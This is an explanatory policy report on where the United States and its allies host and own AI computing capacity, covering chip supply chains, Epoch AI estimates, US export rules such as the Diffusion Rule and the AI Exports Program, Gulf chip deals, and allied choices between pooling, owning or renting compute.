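# Where the United States and its allies build AI computing capacity, and who competes to supply it

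## What AI computing capacity is, and who hosts and owns it

AI computing capacity, or AI compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence models. The chips sit in large data centres, mostly in the United States. Demand is also rising in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, India and the Gulf, where governments are deciding whether to build capacity at home or rent it from American companies. Americans disagree about how much capacity their companies should build or sell abroad. Both debates rely on figures for who "has" how much compute, and those figures vary considerably depending on what one counts.

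### Chips, data centres and clouds

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of a modern AI model's computation. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally developed to render video game graphics. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has one called Trainium.

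The chips sit in data centres, which *Which country in Europe has the most data centres*, by Yanatma, describes as large facilities that house servers, storage and networking equipment. Many data centres do little or no AI work, such as those that hold company records or stream films, and these are growing much more slowly. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put growth in electricity demand in 2025 at 17% for all data centres and 50% for those that focus on AI.

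A cloud company owns computers and rents them out over the internet. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the largest owners of data centres and are called hyperscalers. All except Meta have large cloud businesses. Neoclouds, such as the American company CoreWeave, are newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model. Thousands of chips, wired together into a cluster so that they act as one machine, process an enormous body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. One answer takes little computing, but there are billions of them, and some uses need increasing amounts of computing for each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that AI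 agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use substantially more energy than chatbots because they take in more text, do more computing on it and write longer outputs. Frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the best in the world, need capacity for both training and inference.

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make logic dies, the parts of a chip that calculate, and fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and logic in a step called CoWoS packaging.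 The chips' designers, chiefly Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, sell or use them but leave the manufacturing to others. Epoch AI estimates that these four used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, which suggests that packaging and memory were the tighter constraints. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative. In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judged that chip production had become a binding constraint on the whole build-out. If so, supplying more chips to one country leaves fewer for others, at least for now.

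Allied regions are the US treaty allies in Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, together with close partners. The allies in Canada and Europe belong to NATO, which includes most of the European Union as well as Britain, Norway and Turkey. Ireland, Austria and Switzerland are outside NATO and count as partners. Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines, Thailand and New Zealand have defence treaties with the United States, though it suspended its obligations to New Zealand in the 1980s. India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no such treaty and are also partners. Some Gulf states hold the American legal status of "major non-NATO ally", which eases arms purchases but carries no promise of defence. Taiwan, on which the supply chain depends more than on any other place, has been without a defence treaty since 1980 and is a partner too.

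### Where the chips stand

Saying that a country has AI compute can mean that the chips are located there, that its companies own them, or that its people and companies use them. The difference rarely matters within the United States. For a site at Abilene, Texas, the 2025 edition of Epoch AI's cluster dataset records an expected chain of contracts in which Oracle would take the lease and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent the machines to OpenAI. Every company in the chain is American. The same dataset lists a campus in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 as builder, American companies as operating partners and OpenAI as a user, so the host and the user are subject to different governments.

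Location and ownership differ throughout the industry. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded each country's positions in them, first by company headquarters and then by production location. Switzerland has nine positions by headquarters and one by production, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by production. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor production location is enough by itself to establish that a government has control.

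The most quoted estimate of where capacity is hosted comes from the same cluster dataset. As of May 2025, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. These percentages cover only the clusters Epoch knew about. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, estimates that they made up 10–20% of world AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. The paper still calls the distribution between countries broadly representative, which is plausible where companies publicize their clusters but less certain where they don't. Federal Reserve (2026) staff who used the data treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

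A newer estimate comes from Epoch's explorer of AI chip imports, released in October 2026, which tracks chips across borders through customs records and adds China's domestic production. By this method, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most appear in trade statistics even if no one announces the data centre. In principle it covers most of the market, whereas the cluster dataset covered a fifth at best.

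Customs records are also incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Still, counting buildings and counting shipments are prone to different errors, and both methods put the American share near three-quarters, so their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone.

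With 72% in the United States and 10% in China, all other countries together have received about 18%, and some of that is in places outside the allied regions, such as Malaysia and Brazil. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario of Europe's future with AI, puts Europe's share at roughly 5% of the world total, down from the 6–7% that analysts gave for early 2025.

### Who owns them, and who uses them

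Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had computing power equal to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, about a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of that to Google's own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

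The 71% that five companies own and the 72% that has gone to the United States are different sets of chips. The 71% includes chips outside the United States, where hyperscalers commonly build, while the 72% includes chips in the United States that other companies own, such as a neocloud's chips in New Jersey.

Owners other than the hyperscalers and China hold a little under a quarter of the world's compute. That share includes everything owned by companies and governments in the allied regions, as well as the holdings of CoreWeave and of xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX now owns. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it belongs to the allied companies and governments, because Epoch has no full breakdown of the owners it labels "Other".

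Epoch AI estimates these figures from indirect evidence, because Nvidia does not publish a list of its customers. Nvidia does disclose that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, giving Microsoft about 21% of the revenue in 2025, Meta about 13%, and Amazon and Google around 9% each. It then checks the result against the companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. Epoch raised Meta's share from 11% in this step, because a constant share would have implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom. For other chips, Epoch assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to China. The hyperscaler total is fairly reliable because it rests on Nvidia's own statements, but the split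 between Amazon and Google is less certain. The assumption that Google owns every TPU was due to stop being true in 2026, when Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them.

There is much less public evidence on the third question, who uses the chips. Ownership is a poor guide to use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and most frontier developers rent: OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Hyperscalers sometimes rent too. Meta has contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. A hyperscaler's own chips serve outside customers, its internal AI laboratory, and products such as advertising and search, and Epoch cannot say which of these uses the most. Google owns a quarter of world capacity, but far from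 all of it is devoted to Google's frontier models. The ownership figures also do not show which country a rented chip's user is in. A bank in Frankfurt may run its software on chips in Virginia, and a Chinese company may rent a cluster in Southeast Asia, which the ownership data credit to the cluster's owner.

### How the unit changes the answer

The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, 8-bit being a compact number format now common in AI work. For a stock of chips of several types,

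$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ and $r_i$ is the peak rate of one such chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

This is theoretical peak performance. During inference in particular, a chip often waits for data, because it must repeatedly fetch the model's numbers from memory as it writes an answer. Two chips with the same peak rate can therefore serve very different numbers of users. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) applies a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Countries' shares might also shift under such an index, depending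 on how much memory their chips have.

The other common measure is electric power, which planners and utilities prefer. A gigawatt (GW) of AI capacity means AI data centres that can draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of one nuclear plant. The case of China clearly shows the effect of choosing one measure over the other.

| What the estimate counts | China's share of the world total | Source |
|---|---|---|
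| Performance of known clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Number of AI chips | about 18% | 何 |
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| The same ownership, in gigawatts | about 11.5% | Europe 2031 |

The last two rows describe the same chips. Europe 2031 points out that Chinese hardware is less power-efficient than American hardware, and the two percentages together imply that Chinese-owned chips draw about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as everyone else's. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the computing power, the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The gigawatt figure is the better measure of how much strain China's AI puts on its grid, while H100-equivalents are a closer measure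 of how much AI the country can train or run.

Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, may explain part of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world total, that total was about 20 million. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would then raise China's share from 5% to about 8%, and the full range would put it between 6% and 12%. The 5% and 10% estimates also cover different periods, so they should not be expected to match exactly.

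Counting data centres is the least informative method. The United States had 5,427 of them in 2025, Germany 529, Britain 523 and China 449, according to Yanatma. Germany had more than China but only a marginal share of AI cluster performance. The count includes facilities of every kind and ignores their size. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, yet each would count as one data centre. Very large sites hold only part of the world's compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd sites Epoch was tracking in July 2026, some still under construction, had about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the capacity then deployed.

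Estimates of AI capacity in gigawatts depend on whether they count only the chips or the whole data centre. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 GW, while Europe 2031 puts global AI data centre capacity at the start of that year at about 30 GW. These figures can both be right, because the lower one, from Epoch's chip sales data, is only the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated power. A data centre also has to power the rest of each server, the network and the cooling, and it loses some electricity on the way to the chips. Epoch AI says that a whole facility draws roughly twice what its chips do, and it multiplies by 2.5 in a separate comparison with the peak demand of whole states and countries. At 2.5, 10 GW of chips corresponds to 25 GW of data centres. The remaining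 gap to 30 GW is small, since the first figure was "over" 10 GW and estimates of the stock were still rising. The January release gave more than 15 million H100-equivalents, Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million, and Google's share in the April data implies about 20 million.

Actual power consumption lags behind both figures because Epoch counts chips once the maker has delivered them, and weeks or months can pass before they run. The higher figure is normally better for judging a new project, since developers tend to announce the power of a whole site. By that measure, a 1 GW campus would have been about 3% of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026. Compared with the chips-only figure, it would look like nearly 10%.

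## Two American views: keep frontier computing at home, or sell it to allies

G42 and its American partners plan a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, equal to about a sixth of the world's AI data centre capacity at the start of 2026. Some people in Washington think that helping to build it gives away a strategic asset. Others think that if the United States had refused, the customer would have looked for another supplier. The Biden administration wrote worldwide licensing rules to try to keep most frontier computing in the United States and a few close allies. The Trump administration dropped those rules in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and has promoted exports since.

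### The case for building at home

A cluster that can train a frontier model concentrates a great deal of value on one site: the chips, the developer's software and training data, and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft, foreign jurisdiction, dependency and physical attack as the four dangers of putting such a cluster abroad.

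Foreign intelligence services, non-state groups or employees could steal a model, secretly manipulate it or sabotage the site. This could happen in Texas too, but the US government sees less and has weaker legal powers abroad, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out about the Gulf. Jurisdiction is a problem even in allied countries, because their laws may compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates.

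Dependency on host countries builds up more slowly. Data centres are expensive to replace, so a host country could use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and Washington might have to defend them. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, though it thinks AI clusters are unlikely to become that concentrated. Agreements with host governments also can't guarantee that a site is safe from physical attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026.

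Brookings objects mainly to foreign hosting of frontier development, which includes training runs and the inference researchers do while building a model. Serving ordinary users is different because a data centre near them can answer faster. Someone who wants to keep frontier computing at home can therefore accept large exports of capacity for everyday inference, as long as there is some way to tell how a foreign site is being used.

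The chips also give the United States leverage. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, lists training data, algorithms, advanced chips and large data centres as the main ingredients of frontier AI, and finds that the United States has a monopoly only in designing the chips. On this view, selling them in bulk uses up the one advantage that other countries can't copy. Senate Democrats objected that the Gulf deals of May 2025 would deprive American developers of chips "needed here", according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. That objection is persuasive if chip production is what limits the build-out, as CNAS judged in 2026.

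Keeping clusters at home only works if companies can build them there. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed Special Compute Zones, where the federal government would speed up environmental reviews and the supply of new power so that developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. In return, developers would meet security standards. Both recent administrations have adopted similar policies. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land to lease for AI data centres. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 but issued his own, which also opens federal land and shortens reviews. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

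### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, was the closest the United States came to enforcing worldwide a preference for keeping frontier computing at home. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term. CEPA traces it to a 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42, which raised the question of how much American computing should go to a country with close ties to China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, say the rule tried to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage for deals with individual countries.

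The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Estonia, India, Israel and the Gulf states | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with several ways to get more |
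| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Almost none |

A middle-tier government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. A company there that passed a security review could buy about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, outside the national cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count toward the cap either. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, so that a company could not avoid the chip limits by sending the finished model abroad.

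Under a separate route, American cloud companies needed only a single approval to build in any country in the top two tiers, provided that they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 2.5 million at home and could have placed up to 350,000 in India, for example, which is seven times India's own basic cap. The rule therefore allowed a good deal of capacity abroad but strongly favoured American owners.

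Leading technology companies and several governments objected to the Diffusion Rule, Lawfare reported at the time. Poland, Estonia and Portugal, all NATO members, had less access to chips than Ireland, which is not a member. Trump officials called the rule too complicated and argued that blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. On 12 May 2025, three days before companies had to comply, the administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, did not formally repeal it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Bureau added that no one had ever enforced the rule. It is therefore unknown whether the caps would have kept chips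 from China or led Poland to buy from Huawei.

### The case for exporting

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the fullest case for exports in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. It argues that American companies should sell AI abroad as they already sell chips. By its figures, the United States accounted for 19.2% of world demand for semiconductors in 2024, but American chip companies had 50.4% of the world market and earned about three-quarters of their revenue abroad. The Institute expects foreign sales of AI to pay for more engineers, chip production and data centres at home.

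Supporters of exports also expect early sales to lead to later ones. Nvidia's chips work with CUDA, its own programming software, which most AI developers have learned to use. Each new user gives other programmers a reason to write for the same system and makes it harder for rivals to compete. Technical standards can have the same effect. Around 2000, the American mobile phone standard, CDMA, was arguably the better product, but more companies adopted the European standard, GSM, which had over 90% of the market by 2014. Supporters of exports fear that the United States could likewise end up with better AI technology but fewer users.

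They see China as the rival. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) notes that Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-made models for buyers with little technical expertise. The America First Policy Institute cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which built DeepSeek and Alibaba models into its phones in 2025. The Institute says that over 40% of African smartphone users now default to Chinese AI as a result. That figure seems high, since phones sold earlier would not have come with the models, but the example shows how quickly a manufacturer can spread a default.

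If America refused to sell AI chips to its allies, they mostly would not buy them from China at present. Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, point out that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign buyers. Chinese models are already an alternative to American ones, because anyone can download the best of them. Chinese competition is therefore a more serious threat to American model developers than to Nvidia, at least until Chinese chip production catches up. The strongest argument for selling to allies quickly is that America's chip advantage may be temporary.

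IFP reports that, as of 2025, American companies accounted for more than half of all investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated over a quarter of them. They had not waited for government help, so a government programme has to add to what they already do.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Its official name now has "SI" in place of "AI", because a later order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The main track works as follows:

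1. Companies form a consortium and put together a package covering every layer of the AI "stack": hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications.
2. The consortium applies to the Commerce Department, which decides whether the package serves the national interest. Commerce named four factors for this decision and spent fewer than 70 words explaining them, according to Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026).
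3. Commerce designates the packages that it accepts and adds them to a "menu", which American commercial diplomats offer to foreign governments and companies. A buyer may take one layer and leave the rest.
4. When a buyer chooses a package, the sellers get diplomatic support, faster review of any export licence and priority referral for federal financing.
5. The financing agencies then decide what to offer. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) can guarantee a loan, the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can invest or insure against political risk, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for a feasibility study.

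The call for proposals opened in April 2026 and closed on 30 June. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that Commerce received 78 applications, three times what it had expected. Commerce had planned to decide on each within 60 days, but it didn't name the first 33 consortia until mid-November. Salesforce, the business software company, leads one of them. Its package runs on its own cloud system and offers AI agents built on its own and other companies' models. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) adds that a second track was due to open on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal and don't offer the whole stack.

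By early December 2026 the programme had produced a list of approved sellers but only one project, an AI data centre in South Korea that officials had promoted as the programme's first. Just Security questions whether the programme adds anything in this case, since South Korea already buys from American companies and would probably have built the data centre anyway. It would prefer Commerce to make each applicant name the obstacle blocking a deal and explain how federal help would remove it. But it concedes that the deals that need help most are also the most likely to fail commercially.

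Federal financing is also limited. By IFP's count, EXIM and DFC together have about $305 billion for the next six years, and they must also use it for energy, minerals and transport. DFC has never committed more than $12 billion in a year. American hyperscalers expected to invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone, so a large cloud company may gain more from a quick export licence and an introduction from an ambassador than from the loans.

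IFP would also have the programme favour cloud services run by American companies over chip sales, especially in countries that are not close allies. A cloud company can often start serving customers from existing data centres, and it can check customers' identities and cut them off if necessary. A chip seller loses most of that control once a foreign buyer owns the chips.

### The Gulf agreements and today's licences

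The export policy has moved the most computing power to the Gulf, at least in announced deals. In May 2025 President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and announced agreements with all three. According to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), the Emirati agreement covered the 5 GW campus and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, while the Saudi agreement included more than $80 billion of AI investments between American and Saudi companies. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, spoke of 600,000 chips over three years.

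The chips came much more slowly. Older Biden-era rules, separate from the Diffusion Rule, still required a licence for every sale to either country. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was 7% of one year's chips under the Emirati agreement. According to Just Security, that is enough for a data centre of about 100 MW. At the same ratio, the full Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 1.75 million chips. By July 2026 only a first batch, of undisclosed size, had reached G42.

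On 10 July 2026 the administration moved the UAE into the export category that includes most of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access for G42, which could now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a narrower change, in which only approved entities can buy AI chips this way. Both descriptions fit G42, which is on the approved list. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the list also includes Core42, G42's cloud business, and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Emirati companies that aren't on the list gain much less.

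What the United States received in return is unclear. The Commerce Department cited Emirati support in the war with Iran and commitments to protect sensitive American technology. Just Security found no new security commitments and no concession on the UAE's relations with China or Russia, though Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned. It also notes that the first chip approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture that the Trump and Witkoff families founded. A future administration might view the arrangement less favorably.

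The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a partnership deal with Qatar on 23 November 2026 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. If these chips are similar to the GB300, they would fill a little under 0.9 GW of data-centre capacity.

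For most allies, the rules in December 2026 are looser than the Diffusion Rule would have been. The exceptions are mainly in Southeast Asia.

| Destination | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Canada, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India | Generally not needed |
| UAE | Not needed by the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Needed, with quantities set deal by deal |
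| Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil | Needed since November 2026, except by companies with an American parent that meet reporting requirements |

Thailand is a treaty ally, but the Bureau of Industry and Security put it on the November list because of the risk that chips would be diverted to China. The same rule requires a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. This restores a limit that the UAE had avoided in July.

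### Two objections, and the replies to them

Frontier clusters are hard to build in the United States, which is a problem for people who want to keep them there. Brookings lists slow grid connections, permits, scarce equipment, a shortage of skilled construction workers and growing local opposition. Some American counties have suspended data centre construction, and bills to suspend it statewide are advancing. If a developer can't get power in Virginia but can in Abu Dhabi, keeping it out of Abu Dhabi may just mean the cluster never gets built.

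Even Brookings acknowledges that a new data centre still gets electricity sooner in the United States than in most other countries. American developers are also installing behind-the-meter power, which is generated on site without waiting for a grid connection, faster than developers in most other major economies. Customs-based estimates of where chips end up put the US share of new capacity higher in the first half of 2026 than over the whole period since 2022, so limits on building had not yet pushed much capacity abroad. Those limits could push more abroad later if local bans spread or if demand for power exceeds what developers can generate on site.

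The objection to exports is that American chips will run whatever model the customer chooses. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick found at least 16 companies based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon through its Bedrock service. Many of them use American chips. The Chinese developers gain users, influence and sometimes revenue from computers they could not have bought themselves. The November rule does little to prevent this, because it restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres but leaves a Brazilian or French company free to run a Chinese model.

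Supporters of exports have a partial answer, which is to sell chips, cloud services and models together. IFP warns that selling hardware alone lets Chinese companies put their own software on top of it, and it prefers American-run cloud services partly for that reason. But the programme lets buyers take one layer at a time, and Amazon's American cloud already serves DeepSeek. A better answer may be that keeping the chips at home wouldn't help, since Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks are American companies and also serve Chinese models. Export policy affects how many chips are available to run these models abroad, but customers presumably choose them for their quality and price. The case for exporting chips and cloud services therefore remains largely intact, but the hope that American infrastructure will spread American models looks much weaker.

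### A middle position, and the facts in dispute

In its 2025 report on global compute, CNAS recommended keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying "subfrontier" computing to partners around the world. Britain and Australia, which belong to the AUKUS security partnership with the United States, would become trusted frontier partners and help relieve American bottlenecks. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would get secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in AI compute. Brazil and India would get their own agreements. CNAS also wants to give partners access to useful AI applications, hoping that fewer will want frontier clusters as a result.

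This answers much of the objection about building limits, since a cluster that can't go in Virginia could go in Britain. It is harder to apply in the Gulf. The same chips can train or serve a model, and frontier clusters keep growing, so any fixed line between frontier and subfrontier would soon be out of date. A 5 GW campus is hardly subfrontier, since it would be as large as the clusters for which IFP proposed its zones. CNAS was also writing when Washington could use export licences to impose safeguards on G42. Since July 2026 Washington has had to rely mainly on its power to approve companies and withdraw approval.

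In practice, American policy now depends more on who runs the computing capacity than on where it is. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for sites that American companies operate, and the November rule exempts companies with an American parent from the new licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil. The Diffusion Rule also favoured American cloud companies. The two administrations disagree about location, but they agree that computing abroad is safer when American companies run it.

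Part of the remaining disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of a market. But a lot of it depends on facts:

- **What limits the build-out?** If it is chips, a chip sold to Riyadh is one fewer for an American developer. If it is power and permits at home, a data centre in Riyadh adds to the total that American companies can build.
- **How much foreign demand needs computing nearby?** If customers abroad can use data centres in the United States without much loss, the case for exporting hardware shrinks, though American companies could still sell them cloud services.
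- **Do buyers have another supplier?** Refusing to sell is riskier if an ally can turn to Huawei, or build something adequate of its own, within a few years.
- **What does the host gain?** A country that houses a large cluster may learn to build frontier models or acquire power over the company that runs it. It may also end up with little more than the electricity bill and some tax revenue, in which case the danger of building abroad is mostly theft and attack.

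## Three allied views: pool capacity, own it, or rent it

Washington may see a data centre in Finland or South Korea as a sale, a security risk or both, but to the Finnish or South Korean government it is one of several ways to get enough computing capacity. Allied governments could build jointly with the United States, buy their own large stock of chips, or rent from whichever cloud company offers the best terms and spend the savings on something else. Most do some of each, but advocates of the three approaches disagree about which should get more money.

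### Pooling capacity

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that no democracy, including the United States, can build enough AI capacity alone. Slow grid connections and local opposition limit what the United States can build at home. The Gulf can build quickly but is probably too small to make up the difference. Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against about 4,300 in the United States. AI data centres are on course to consume hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Sites in the Gulf also don't help users in East Asia who need near-instant responses, or companies required by national law to process data at home.

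Allies could supply much of what is missing. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, Australia has sun, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Together, the United States, its main treaty allies and India generate considerably more electricity than China.

The coalition would be a loose network without a formal organisation. Most rich countries screen foreign investment in sensitive industries, and members would review one another's AI projects faster. At home, each would give priority for permits and grid connections to some data centres, such as those that pay for new power lines or agree to use less electricity when supply is short. Their joint supply chain policy would focus on areas China dominates, such as processing critical minerals. India, Japan and the United States could guarantee purchases from new producers,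 and South Korea could provide cheap finance.

Members would also agree common standards for reporting AI incidents, recognise one another's safety tests and do joint research on safeguards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest a negotiated successor to the Diffusion Rule, under which members would get preferential access to chips in return for keeping to shared security standards for data centres.

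The United States would gain sites, electricity and capital, and could spread the local burden of construction across more countries. In exchange, it would have to exempt allies from its tariffs and stop setting export rules alone, and some jobs and tax revenue would go abroad. The allies would get more data centres, better access to American chips and a say in the rules for frontier AI. They would have to accept the power lines and buildings, give up some freedom to regulate American technology companies, and tie themselves more closely to American suppliers. Europe may find this hard. According to the Carnegie paper, Brussels has often put more effort into regulating American companies than into helping European competitors.

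The most serious objection to pooling is that a loose network couldn't stop a future American president from putting tariffs on allies or withholding chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the worries about American reliability understandable, but reply that the allies can't do without American technology and capital. They are right, but that dependence is also why the allies are worried. Other groupings are possible. France and the UAE are pursuing a joint data centre venture worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has advocated coalitions of middle powers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such arrangements either to lack the scale to compete with China or to tie democracies to states that don't share their principles. But the United States eased chip exports to the UAE a month after their Carnegie paper was published, so membership of a democratic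 coalition would now bring less of an advantage.

Pooling sites also adds little if chips are scarce. For this reason, Europe 2031 expects that hosting more AI capacity in Europe would leave the world total about the same. The Carnegie paper partly accepts this, since it calls for a larger share of the build-out in democracies, not a faster build-out overall. But moving chips from Texas to Finland wouldn't change the democracies' share. To raise it, the coalition would have to attract chips that would otherwise go to the Gulf or another non-democratic host.

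### Owning it

The case for ownership is that AI services cannot be stockpiled. A country can store oil or gas, but if it rents its computing abroad, it loses the service when the supplier turns it off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that this could happen if the exporter raises prices, gives scarce capacity to other customers, changes company policy, or comes under sanctions or attack. Europe 2031 concludes that a continent should own a meaningful share of the world's AI compute, so that foreign companies and governments "will think twice" before restricting its access. In the paper's preferred scenario, Europe triples its share to 15% by 2031.

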